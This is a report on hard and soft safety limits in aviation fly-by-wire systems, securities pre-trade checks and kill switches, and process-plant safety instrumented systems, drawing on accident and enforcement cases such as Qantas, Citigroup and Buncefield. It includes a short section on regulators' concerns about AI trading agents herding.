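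An override would probably not have prevented many of the injuries. The captain pulled back promptly, but the aircraft threw people out of their seats within the first two seconds. A pilot would have had to recognise the error and overpower the controls almost instantly.

### How the flaw passed certification

Airbus's engineers had introduced the flaw in the early 1990s while fixing another problem found in flight tests. Their safety assessment considered the danger that a false angle-of-attack reading could pitch the aircraft down. It did not include two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, because neither Airbus nor the maker of the air data units knew that a unit could fail this way. The spikes have appeared only three times in 128 million hours of operation. The ATSB thought that a systematic check of how the software moved between modes could probably have found the flaw.

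This limiter was complicated because it had to determine which sensor readings were valid, although a limiter is supposed to be easier to verify than the controller. The ATSB mentions further checks that might have helped, including one that compared angle of attack with pitch, which are about equal in level flight. With the nose only slightly above the horizon, an angle of attack of 26° would have meant that the aircraft was descending at an angle of more than 20°, when it was actually flying level. But each extra check adds complexity and could introduce new errors.

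The A330 and the related A340 had flown 28 million hours with only this one accident of its kind, a rate of about 0.36 per 10 million hours. ATSB classed the effect as hazardous but not catastrophic, so the rate met the certification target of one per 10 million. But one event is weak evidence for a rate. If the true rate were 1.7 per 10 million, which would miss the target, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no more than one such accident in that time.

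Airbus's redesign removed the 1.2-second hold. The new software monitors each sensor for erratic readings and rejects an unreliable unit for the rest of the flight. According to a separate ATSB notice, false data from any one of the three units no longer affects the result.

### Two frozen sensors near Bilbao

Six years later, two angle-of-attack sensors failed on a Lufthansa A321 with 109 people on board. According to BFU's report, the aircraft left Bilbao, Spain, on 5 November 2014 and climbed through rain and cloud into air at −35°C. Sensors 1 and 2 froze within about a minute of each other, at an angle of around 4.5°.

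The frozen readings did no harm at first because they were below AlphaProt. As the aircraft sped up, AlphaProt fell to 4.2°. The co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed display and disengaged the autopilot. This slightly lowered the threshold for activating the protection, which took effect at once and pushed the nose down. That could not reduce the reading because the sensors could not move.

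The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute, although the co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back. The captain took over, pulled it fully back and levelled off about 4,000 feet lower. Meanwhile the computers rejected sensor 3, the only one still working properly, because its readings differed from the other two. The pilots had to keep pulling on the stick for almost an hour, until technicians on the ground helped them switch off one of the air data units. This put the aircraft into alternate law, which disabled the protection, and they landed safely.

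The pilots were fortunate that pulling the stick fully back stopped the nose from dropping. Airbus warned airlines that this might not work at higher Mach numbers. If AlphaMax, the largest angle of attack a pilot can request, fell below the frozen sensor reading, the computers would lower the nose even with the stick fully back. *AD 2015-0087* (2015), a directive from the European regulator EASA, required airlines to replace angle-of-attack sensors.

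The ATSB reports that when Airbus designed the A330 and A340, it knew two similar wrong readings could outvote a correct one, but judged a simultaneous failure "extremely improbable". That judgement is reasonable if sensors fail independently, but ice can cause sensors of the same design to fail together. Multiplying their separate probabilities can then greatly understate the risk. For example, if each of two sensors had a one in 100,000 chance of freezing on a flight, multiplying would give a one in 10 billion chance of both freezing.

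Frozen sensors can also prevent protection from activating when it is needed. In November 2008, an A320 crashed near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board, while its crew was testing the low-speed protections. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had entered two angle-of-attack sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, and the water later froze. The crew didn't know the sensors were stuck, so they slowed the aircraft and waited for the protection to act until the aircraft stalled.

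### What accident rates show

Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that fatal accidents involving loss of control in flight are 90% less frequent on fourth-generation airliners, which have fly-by-wire controls and envelope protection, than on third-generation airliners. The fourth generation had made more than 257 million flights by the end of 2023. Airbus says envelope protection has contributed to the reduction, which is plausible because the protections directly address stalls and extreme attitudes.

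The comparison does not show how much of the 90% comes from envelope protection. Fourth-generation aircraft are newer and differ in other ways, and their airlines and crews may differ too. These aircraft also have fewer accidents overall. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives their ten-year average as 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, against at least 0.12 for the third generation. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the result.

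Airbus's definitions exclude some accidents that are evidence against flight-envelope protection. The loss-of-control category excludes accidents caused mainly by a system failure, so it might not include a crash that began with false sensor data. The analysis also omits test and acceptance flights, including the one that crashed at Perpignan.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) allows a closer comparison between two families of similar size. The older A320 family has had 0.07 fatal hull losses (accidents that destroy an aircraft or leave it beyond economic repair) per million departures. The Boeing 737-600 to -900, which has conventional controls and no comparable envelope protection, has had 0.08. With non-fatal hull losses included, the rates are 0.17 and 0.16. These totals cover all causes, including runway accidents that envelope protection cannot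 prevent, so they do not contradict Airbus's figure, but they suggest that protection has not made a large difference to total losses between these two families. The fatal rates are based on only 14 and 11 accidents, so a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

Loss-of-control accidents are now too rare to show quickly whether hard or soft limits are safer. According to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026), the airline association IATA recorded none in 2025, for only the second time. Airbus's 90% figure can't settle the question either, because Airbus counts the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, as protected aircraft.

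### Sensors or judgement

A limit that nobody can override depends on accurate sensors, and adding an override makes safety depend on the judgement of the person using it. The Qantas captain responded correctly but briefly had no control over the aircraft's pitch. The pilots of flight 447 had full control of a stalled aircraft and kept it stalled. In securities trading, where staff can dismiss some alerts about unusual orders, the main concern is poor judgement by staff.

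The better choice depends on which error is more likely and which does more harm. Airliners have three sets of sensors, and false activations have been very rare, which favours hard limits. The case for hard limits is weaker if a machine has a single sensor or infers its state from a camera image, or if a false activation could be catastrophic. Designers can make hard limits safer by restricting what the protection itself can command, as Airbus did on the A330.

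Some designs combine soft and hard limits. For the Flying V, Atmaca and colleagues use a soft limit on bank angle with a hard limit beyond it. This gives the pilot some discretion, but a sensor fault could still trigger the hard limit wrongly.

Crews can also, in effect, override Airbus's limits by switching off air data units until the aircraft reverts to alternate law. This takes deliberate action, so a startled pilot is unlikely to do it by accident, but it works only if the crew knows which units to switch off. The Lufthansa crew had no procedure for its situation and needed almost an hour. After the Qantas accident, Airbus issued a procedure for that type of fault. When another Qantas A330 developed the same fault in December 2008, its crew switched off the air data from the faulty unit within 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down.

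## Pre-trade checks and kill switches in securities markets

In a securities market, the controller is a trader or a trading program, each command is an order to buy or sell, and the actuator is the electronic connection to an exchange. The limiter is a set of pre-trade checks that a broker's software runs on every order before passing it on. A program can send thousands of orders in a few seconds, while a control surface can only move so fast. Completed trades are generally not reversed.

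### "Naked" access and the 2010 rule

Only registered brokers can be members of a US exchange, so investment funds and other customers trade through a broker and under its identifier. The SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, explains in its release adopting Rule 15c3-5 that some customers' orders pass through the broker's systems on the way to the exchange, while others bypass them under an arrangement called sponsored access. Sponsored access is "naked" if nothing checks the orders before they reach the exchange.

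A broker that gave naked access was legally responsible for trades that it might not know about and could not stop. Some brokers relied only on their customers' assurances that they had their own checks. The SEC gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010 and adopted it that November, citing the flash crash in May as an example of how fast prices can move. Because the rule requires checks before an order enters the market, it ended naked access. Brokers had to comply by July 2011.

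### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker to set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, and to reject any order that would exceed the applicable threshold. The thresholds apply in the aggregate, so a customer cannot avoid them by spreading orders across several exchanges.

The broker must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The SEC gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a cap on order value would miss the error, but comparing the order's price with the current share price would catch it.

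These checks must run automatically. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) confirms that they cover orders that people type in as well as orders that programs generate. The only exception is trades that involve no electronic system before they are complete.

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. It may buy the software from another company, but that company must be independent of the customer. Only the broker's staff may change the thresholds, so they are hard limits for the customer. The SEC reasoned that a customer who controlled the checks would be "policing itself". The broker may delegate some regulatory checks, but not the credit and capital checks, to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the end investor better.

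At least once a year, the broker must review how well its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The rule requires "appropriate" thresholds but sets no dollar amounts. SEC staff expect a broker to be able to show why it chose each threshold and how it meaningfully limits the broker's exposure. This lets one rule cover both small retail brokers and high-speed trading firms, but even a check that works perfectly gives little protection if its threshold is too high.

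### One order through the checks

Suppose a broker sets a $10 million threshold for a fund. The fund holds $6 million of shares and has $3 million of open buy orders, which the exchange has accepted but not yet matched with sellers. The fund's trading program now sends an order to buy 40,000 shares at $50, for a total of $2 million.

| Check | Limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Within 5% of the last trade, at $49.80 | 0.4% above | Pass |
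| Size | $2.5 million per order | $2 million | Pass |
| Duplicates | No identical order in the past second | None | Pass |
| Exposure | $10 million in total | $6m + $3m + $2m = $11 million | Reject |

The broker rejects the order, so it never reaches the exchange. The fund could still send an order for $1 million, or cancel some of its open orders and try again.

The exposure check counts open orders as if they had already gone through. If it counted only completed trades, the total would be $8 million and the new order would pass. The fund would then hold $11 million if all its orders went through. As with the water tank, the limiter has to allow for earlier commands that have not yet taken full effect. One respondent to the SEC's consultation asked for the check to count only completed trades, but the SEC refused because exposure can build up too quickly.

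Some traders place many orders expecting only a few to execute, so counting every order in full can greatly overstate their risk. The SEC therefore lets brokers discount open orders using a model of how many will execute, as long as they keep checking the model's accuracy. If the model predicts that half the fund's open orders will execute, the total is $6m + $1.5m + $2m = $9.5m, and the new order passes. But a sudden fall in prices can execute many buy orders that would normally have gone unfilled, so the model may underestimate the risk when the threshold matters most.

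A cruder method is to set a separate limit at each exchange, so that each check needs data from only that exchange. If a broker gives the fund access to five exchanges and sets a limit of $2 million at each, the total can't exceed $10 million. But the SEC does not let the broker shift unused allowance from one exchange to another, so this method rejects some harmless orders.

### Citigroup's error of 2 May 2022

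Citigroup's London trading business had both hard and soft limits, which it called blocks, when a trader entered an order more than 7,600 times too large. Two UK regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, investigated, and each described the incident in a *Final Notice* (2024).

The trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The trader checked the total in a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was unavailable, so the system used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure. Other fields displayed the correct value, but the trader did not check them.

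At 08:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible at once. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without scrolling through the list. A final confirmation box showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
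| Stopped by two hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Stopped by missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to a trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after they began to execute | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The two hard blocks rejected any single order worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares. Together with the missing data and closed markets, they kept $255 billion from reaching the algorithm. The trader overrode all the soft blocks, which covered orders above $50 million, orders above 30% of a share's average daily trading volume, and baskets above $100 million.

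The missing price data weakened two protections. It produced the misleading total and kept the basket warning from showing a value. That warning, which read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", was at the bottom of the list.

Traders also had reason to take the pop-up lightly. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader told Citigroup that the pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors had warned that nobody was checking whether overrides were appropriate.

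The algorithm was designed to get a good price, but it was also an important protection. It divided each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, so less than 1% of the $189 billion had sold when the trader cancelled the orders 14 minutes later. Automatic controls in the same system suspended most of the orders as they executed, mainly because the orders were generating messages too fast. Another control, which suspended trading in any share whose price had moved by 15%, caught only eight orders. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

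The main control missing in London was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Each of the 349 orders was capped at $2 billion, so the basket could total up to $698 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013, and by the time of the error it was set at $4 billion, which would have stopped the entire basket. London also had no hard block on orders that were large relative to a share's daily trading volume when they went through the algorithm, though it had one for orders sent straight to exchanges.

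Citigroup added both blocks within two weeks and cut the cap on single orders to $250 million. But the new basket cap of $4 billion is still 69 times what the trader meant to sell. A basket of $580 million, ten times the intended size, would fall below the cap, and stopping it might again depend on the soft blocks.

Human monitoring did not help. The team that normally watched the algorithm was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. A third team's system filtered out most of the warnings, and that team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. The trader had found the mistake alone by noticing an unexpected position in a risk report. By then, one European share index had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million in total.

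Earlier incidents had exposed other weaknesses in Citigroup's limits. In January 2021 its staff switched off some checks that duplicated others, and a software bug switched off several more. That May, a program sent about 600 orders a second for a single share and generated more than a million before staff stopped it. The monitoring team received no alerts because the checks that would have sent them were disabled. In another system, Citigroup intended the maximum value of price quotes as a firm control, but it was a soft limit for some traders because they could change their own maximums. They did so about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, and 31 of the changes were increases.

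### Kill switches and the positions they leave

A firm also needs a kill switch, which cancels in bulk orders that have already passed its checks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), known as RTS 6, requires one for algorithmic trading in the EU. A trading firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market where it trades. It must also know which program, trader or client is behind each order, so that it can stop a faulty program without stopping the rest.

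The firm decides who may use the switch, but its compliance staff must either have access to it or be able, at any time, to reach somebody who does. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, explains that a firm must be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, with a single decision, though it does not need one button for all its systems. Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel the basket, and succeeded about three minutes after the first sign of trouble.

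Exchanges offer similar controls. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2020) describes a set that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) designed to supplement brokers' own checks. A broker sets thresholds and chooses what the exchange will do when the broker crosses one: notify it, block its new orders, or cancel its orders and keep it out until it is reinstated. The controls are optional, but every order passes through the checks, so a broker gains no speed by leaving them off.

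The broker's clearing firm, which settles its trades and may worry about its losses, can set thresholds too. But FinanceFeeds' *NYSE proposes pre-trade risk controls for entering and clearing firms* reports that the exchange acts on the clearing firm's instructions only if the broker has agreed.

A kill switch cancels only orders that have not yet executed. Suppose a faulty program has bought $50 million of shares and has another $30 million of buy orders open. The switch cancels the open orders, but the firm still owns the $50 million of shares and loses $2 million if their price falls by 4%. Selling them all quickly may push the price down. In 2012, a faulty program at the US broker Knight Capital built up billions of dollars of unwanted positions, which could not be reversed by cancelling orders.

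Blocking an order can increase a firm's risk if the order was meant to offset another trade. In May 2018, Citigroup was due to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff noticed only the rejected purchase and resubmitted it in two parts, one of which arrived in time. Citigroup bought 2 million shares without a matching sale, which pushed up the price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

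Shutting down a trading program does not by itself make a firm safe, because the firm may still hold open positions. RTS 6 therefore requires a plan for managing those positions. Firms must also be able to shut down a program without disrupting the market.

### EU requirements and trading halts

RTS 6 specifies the checks firms must run, while the US rule mostly describes what the checks should achieve. Under RTS 6, firms must block orders outside a set price range, cap each order's value and number of shares, and limit how many messages they send. They must also cap how many times a trading strategy can run. When a strategy reaches its cap, the trading system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Like the US rule, RTS 6 lets each firm set its own limits.

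RTS 6 also allows a firm to override its checks and send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances and only for that specific trade. The risk management function must verify the decision, and a designated person must authorise it. Traders therefore cannot bypass the limit on their own, but the firm can still make an unusual trade for a good reason. Real-time monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds, although Citigroup's experience shows that alerts achieve little if nobody acts on them.

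A regulation this detailed can still leave large differences in practice. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* reports that EU regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade checks in 2024, following the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. When ESMA (2026) published new guidance for national supervisors in February 2026, it listed pre-trade controls among the areas where their practices had diverged.

Trading halts work at the level of the whole market and respond to prices, so they can take effect before anyone finds out which firm is at fault. In the EU, the FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to have mechanisms for managing volatility. US exchanges restrict trading in a single share when its price moves too far too fast, and they can also halt the whole stock market. In March 2020 they halted the market for 15 minutes on four days, each time after the S&P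 500 share index had fallen 7% from its previous close.

Halts give people time to find errors and reconsider their orders, but they start only after prices have moved. The fall of about 4% during Citigroup's error would not have triggered a halt at the 7% threshold. Halts also stop everyone from trading, including investors who would have bought at the lower price and firms that need to reduce their risk. Checks on each firm's orders can prevent such a fall, but they can't detect when many firms' orders are acceptable individually but dangerous together.

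### Weak controls at US brokers

More than a decade after Rule 15c3-5 took effect, FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, still finds basic weaknesses in their controls. In its 2026 findings, FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists brokers that set thresholds too high for their business or could not justify them. Some left certain order types out of their price checks. Others raised a customer's limit during the day without approval or without making sure it later returned to its original value. Citigroup's 15% price control was similarly a temporary change that became permanent.

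FINRA also criticises brokers that run separate systems without considering their combined effect. A customer can then send too many messages in total while staying within the limit on each connection. Some brokers relied on an exchange's or vendor's checks without understanding how they worked, or let the exchange set the thresholds. FINRA does not say how many brokers had each problem, so its list shows that these failures persist but not how common they are.

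FINRA recommends several practices that would have helped at Citigroup. It suggests having a backup source of price data and testing whether hard blocks trigger. For soft blocks, it recommends that staff record why they released an order and that a supervisor review their reasons. This makes careless overrides easier to find, though a review after the trade can't prevent the first one.

### AI agents in trading

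Existing checks cover orders from AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. Rule 15c3-5 applies to every electronic order, whatever produced it, and the exposure check in the earlier example doesn't use any information about how the fund's program made its decision. The check would also reject the order if an AI agent misread the market and tried to buy $2 million of shares.

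So far, AI agents seem to do little trading. In *Agents of change*, a speech published on 30 June, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, reports that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warns that this could change quickly. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules* cites a survey figure that 52% of finance firms already use AI agents, but this covers all uses, not only trading.

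Breeden's main concern about trading is herding, in which many agents respond to the same event in the same way and make a price movement worse. Limits on individual firms do little to prevent this. If 200 firms each have a limit of $10 million and their agents all sell at once, they can sell $2 billion of shares without any firm breaking its limit. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank's tests would focus on herding. Breeden says the Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

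The simulations could also explore possible safeguards. One is to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives, which depends on the agents being right. Another is guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Breeden raises this as a research question and does not propose a rule in the speech.

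A market-wide kill switch would face the same difficulties as existing kill switches and halts. It would leave every firm with the positions it already held. If it stopped only AI agents, the authorities would need to know which orders came from them. RTS 6 would help, because it requires firms to be able to trace each order to a program, but exchanges would need that information during a crisis. Stopping the agents could also remove many of the remaining buyers and make prices fall further. If it stopped everybody, it would work much like a trading halt, except that evidence of faulty models could trigger it instead of a fall in prices. It might then act earlier, if somebody recognised the fault in time.

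Breeden also doubts that a person could realistically approve everything an agent does. Citigroup's error supports her doubt, since a person clicked through two warning screens for a single basket of shares. If agents trade at scale, controls will have to be mainly automatic, and regulators have not settled what those automatic limits should be for the market as a whole.

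## Safety instrumented systems in process plants

Most process plants have a safe state, unlike markets, where a halt leaves firms holding whatever they have already bought. Plant designers therefore install two systems. The basic process control system continuously adjusts valves and pumps to keep the plant productive. The safety instrumented system (SIS) stays idle in normal operation and trips the plant when a measurement crosses a threshold.

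The main standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants is IEC 61511. The current edition of its first part is IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), amended in 2017. It defines a basic process control system as one that makes the process operate as desired but performs no safety instrumented function. A safety instrumented function is a complete protective action, such as shutting a valve when tank pressure gets too high. IEC sells the current edition, and only the 2003 text of the design clauses is free to read, in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009). The 2016 edition revised the rules on redundant hardware, expanded those on relying on the control system for protection, and added a security risk assessment.

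### Sensor, logic solver and final element

*Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) divides an SIS into three parts. Sensors measure the process, a logic solver decides whether to trip, and final elements such as valves and circuit breakers carry out the trip.

In a typical function, a transmitter measures the pressure in a tank and sends the reading to the logic solver. If the reading passes the trip threshold, the logic solver switches off the signal that keeps a shutdown valve open, and a spring closes the valve. A power cut also removes the signal and closes the valve, so engineers call the valve fail-safe.

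Designers define the safe state separately for each safety function because shutting down is not always safe. Some chemical plants have to keep running until a reaction is complete, and a nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water flowing.

Under the 2003 edition, an SIS that has tripped a plant must normally hold it in the safe state until somebody resets the SIS. The plant also normally needs a manual way to trip it, such as an emergency stop button, that does not go through the logic solver.

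A sensor can fail by missing a real danger or by reporting one that does not exist. Designers often install several sensors and combine their signals by voting.

| Sensors that must read high | One sensor stuck at a low reading | One sensor stuck at a high reading |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | Misses the danger | False trip |
| Either of two | Still trips | False trip |
| Both of two | Misses the danger | No false trip |
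| Any two of three | Still trips | No false trip |

Two-out-of-three voting is the only arrangement in the table that tolerates one failure of either kind. It does not tolerate two sensors failing in the same way, as happened on the Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao.

### How much protection a hazard needs

The standard grades each safety function by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), using four safety integrity levels that differ by factors of ten.

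| Safety integrity level | PFD | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Engineers usually rate safety functions needed no more than once a year by their probability of failure on demand (PFD). For functions needed more often, they specify dangerous failures per hour. According to Lundteigen, safety integrity levels 1 and 2 are often enough in process plants because several systems together reduce the risk. Railway signalling needs level 4 because it alone controls when a train may proceed.

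Engineers can choose the level with a layer-of-protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a fault by the chance that each protection fails. Suppose a control fault that could overfill a tank of fuel happens 0.2 times a year, or once in five years. An alarm then tells an operator to stop the flow, and this fails one time in ten. If fuel escapes, it has a one in ten chance of igniting. Without an SIS, the expected number of fires is:

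0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002 a year

Without the SIS, the tank would have one fire in 500 years, or 0.002 a year. If the company's target is one in 100,000 years, or 0.00001 a year, the SIS's probability of failure on demand (PFD) can be at most 0.00001 / 0.002 = 0.005. This falls within level 2, but specifying only the level is not enough, because a level 2 function with a PFD of 0.009 would miss the target.

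Multiplying the figures assumes that the protections fail independently. If the original fault is a stuck level sensor and the operator's alarm uses the same sensor, the alarm never sounds, and the frequency without an SIS is 0.02 fires a year instead of 0.002. An SIS with a PFD of 0.005 would then leave 0.0001 fires a year, ten times the target. To meet the target, the SIS would need a PFD of 0.0005, which is level 3.

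Under the 2003 edition, a company that has not built its control system to the safety standard may not claim that the system reduces a risk by more than a factor of ten. It also may not assume that dangerous control failures happen less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A company therefore cannot avoid installing an SIS merely by claiming that its control system is very reliable.

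### Hidden failures and proof tests

A shutdown valve may stay open for years before anyone needs it to close. If it seizes in that time, normal operation does not reveal the problem. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure and use periodic proof tests to look for it.

Suppose a device has a dangerous undetected failure rate λ of one in a million hours, and technicians test it once a year, so the interval τ is 8,760 hours. Just after a test, the chance that the device has failed is about zero. It rises steadily to λτ, or 0.0088, just before the next test. The PFD is the average over the interval:

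PFD ≈ λτ / 2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044

Testing every two years would double this to 0.0088, which is still within level 2 but above the 0.005 maximum for the fuel tank. Even with yearly tests, the device uses most of that allowance, which has to cover the sensor, logic solver and valve together because their PFDs roughly add up.

Companies rarely test a whole safety function at once. To check a pressure transmitter, technicians isolate it from the process while control room operators block the trip so that production can continue. The technicians then raise the pressure in the transmitter's tubing to the trip threshold, and the operators check that the logic solver registers it. This does not show whether the shutdown valve closes. Closing the valve completely might mean stopping the plant, so technicians may move it only 20% of the way, which shows whether it is stuck but not whether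 it leaks when closed.

Even a complete set of separate tests can miss faults. Closing all of a plant's valves at once might take more hydraulic power than the shared supply can deliver, and the plant may have no practical way to test this. Lundteigen gives the example of a test that finds 85% to 95% of hidden failures.

Failures that tests miss can add more to the PFD than those they find. Suppose yearly tests find 90% of hidden failures in the example device, and the other 10% stay hidden until the company replaces the device after 15 years. The detectable failures contribute 0.9 × 0.0044 = 0.0039 to the PFD. The others contribute 0.1 × 0.000001 × 131,400 / 2 = 0.0066, because they stay hidden for much longer. The total is 0.0105, which puts the device in level 1.

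### Independence and duplication

Installing two devices, either of which can trip the plant, lowers the PFD. If they fail independently, the average probability that both are out of action is (λτ)² / 3, or about 0.000026, which is 170 times lower than for one device. It is slightly higher than the square of 0.0044 because both devices are most likely to have failed towards the end of the same test interval.

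But some causes, such as corrosion, a design error or a badly trained technician, can disable both devices at once. Engineers often model this by assuming that a fixed share of each device's failures, called the beta factor, comes from causes that disable all the devices. If the beta factor is 5%, these common causes behave like a single device that fails a twentieth as often, and add 0.05 × 0.0044 = 0.00022 to the PFD. That is more than eight times the probability that both devices fail independently.

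Lundteigen calculates what happens as the number of devices increases.

| Devices, any of which can trip the plant | PFD if independent | PFD with a 5% common-cause share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| 2 | 0.000026 | 0.00024 |
| 3 | 0.00000017 | 0.00022 |
| 4 | 0.0000000012 | 0.00022 |

The second device helps a great deal, but the third and fourth add almost nothing because they do not reduce common-cause failures. Cutting the common-cause share from 5% to 1% would lower the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of two devices to about 0.00007, a third of the PFD of four devices at 5%.

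The simple model overestimates the risk for larger groups, since a shared cause may disable only some of the devices. The alternative PDS method multiplies the common-cause term by 0.5 for three devices and 0.3 for four. Four devices at 5% then also reach about 0.00007, the same as two devices that have less in common.

Lundteigen gives a typical range of 1% to 10% for the common-cause share, and explains that such failures are too rare to measure easily, so the estimates combine operating data with expert judgement. One checklist awards points for measures such as separate cables, different technologies and staff who understand common causes, then converts the total into a percentage.

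Common-cause failures can also lower the safety integrity level (SIL) of a whole function. One of Lundteigen's examples has three sensors with two-out-of-three voting, one logic solver and two valves. If all the devices fail independently, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.00075, which is in the SIL 3 range. If 5% of sensor failures and 10% of valve failures have a common cause, the PFD is 0.0022, which is in the SIL 2 range. The valves account for about two-thirds of the higher PFD, so a more reliable logic solver would make little difference.

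### What IEC 61511 requires on separation

Under the 2003 edition, a control system that does not meet the safety standard must be separate from the SIS and independent enough not to compromise it. The two may exchange data if doing so does not compromise the SIS. Designers must also consider causes that could disable several protections at once, such as a deposit that plugs both a relief valve and the SIS sensors.

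The 2003 edition allows the control system and the SIS to share some equipment. If both use the same valve to stop the flow into a tank, a valve that jams open can cause the tank to overfill and also prevent the SIS from stopping it. The company may share such a device only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide from an industry group, gives further reasons to keep the SIS separate from the controller. As with other limiters, a company does not have to recheck a separate SIS each time it changes the controller. A separate SIS is also easier to assess and to protect from unauthorised changes.

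The degree of separation between the control system and the SIS varies widely. In older plants, the two often have no connection and come from different suppliers. Other plants link them with a simple data cable, or put them on one network with a shared engineering workstation. A few run both in the same logic solver. The Association reported in 2017 that shared networks were increasingly common. It warns that security risks grow with integration, and that the same team may design and maintain both systems.

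### Buncefield

The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, England, shows that two apparently independent protections can both be out of action. *Buncefield*, the investigation report by the UK regulators (the Competent Authority), says petrol began flowing into Tank 912 on the evening of 10 December 2005. A gauge displayed the tank's level in the control room and fed three alarms, set at successively higher levels. An independent high-level switch, set above all three, should have sounded another alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines.

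At 03:05 the gauge stuck while the tank continued to fill. None of the three alarms could sound because they all used the gauge's reading, and the switch did not work either. Petrol began to overflow at 05:37, and more than 250,000 litres escaped. The vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across. At 06:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm button, which started a firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, partly because it was early on a Sunday. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and lasted five days.

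The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The manufacturer had not made this clear, and the contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering, so they did not fit it. After periodic tests, they left the lever either in the position that disabled the switch or free to fall into it. The PFD formula assumes that a test leaves the device working, but these tests could leave the switch disabled.

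The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, a rate of about 50 times a year. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. They did not always log the fault, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. A later version of the gauge software could have raised an alarm when the reading stayed still during filling, but the site had not upgraded.

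The gauge and the switch had separate sensors and failed for different technical reasons. But the same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the site's managers did not monitor the reliability of either. The Competent Authority points out that the gauge was unreliable and the switch was frequently disabled, so each made the site more dependent on the other. Analysing the hardware alone would have missed this shared weakness. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 acknowledges that engineers can assess many systematic causes of failure only qualitatively, so a calculated PFD can look more precise than it is.

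Supervisors had few other ways to prevent the overflow. The control room display had an emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. Supervisors also could not see the pipeline's flow rate, which rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

HSE's *Buncefield response* reports that the courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. The Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* puts most emphasis on keeping fuel inside the tank and calls for high-integrity systems to do so.

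### Bypasses and false trips

Staff sometimes have to disable part of an SIS to test or repair it while the plant runs. They may block a sensor's signal, hold a valve's command in its normal state or open a pipe around the valve. The IEC calls each of these a bypass.
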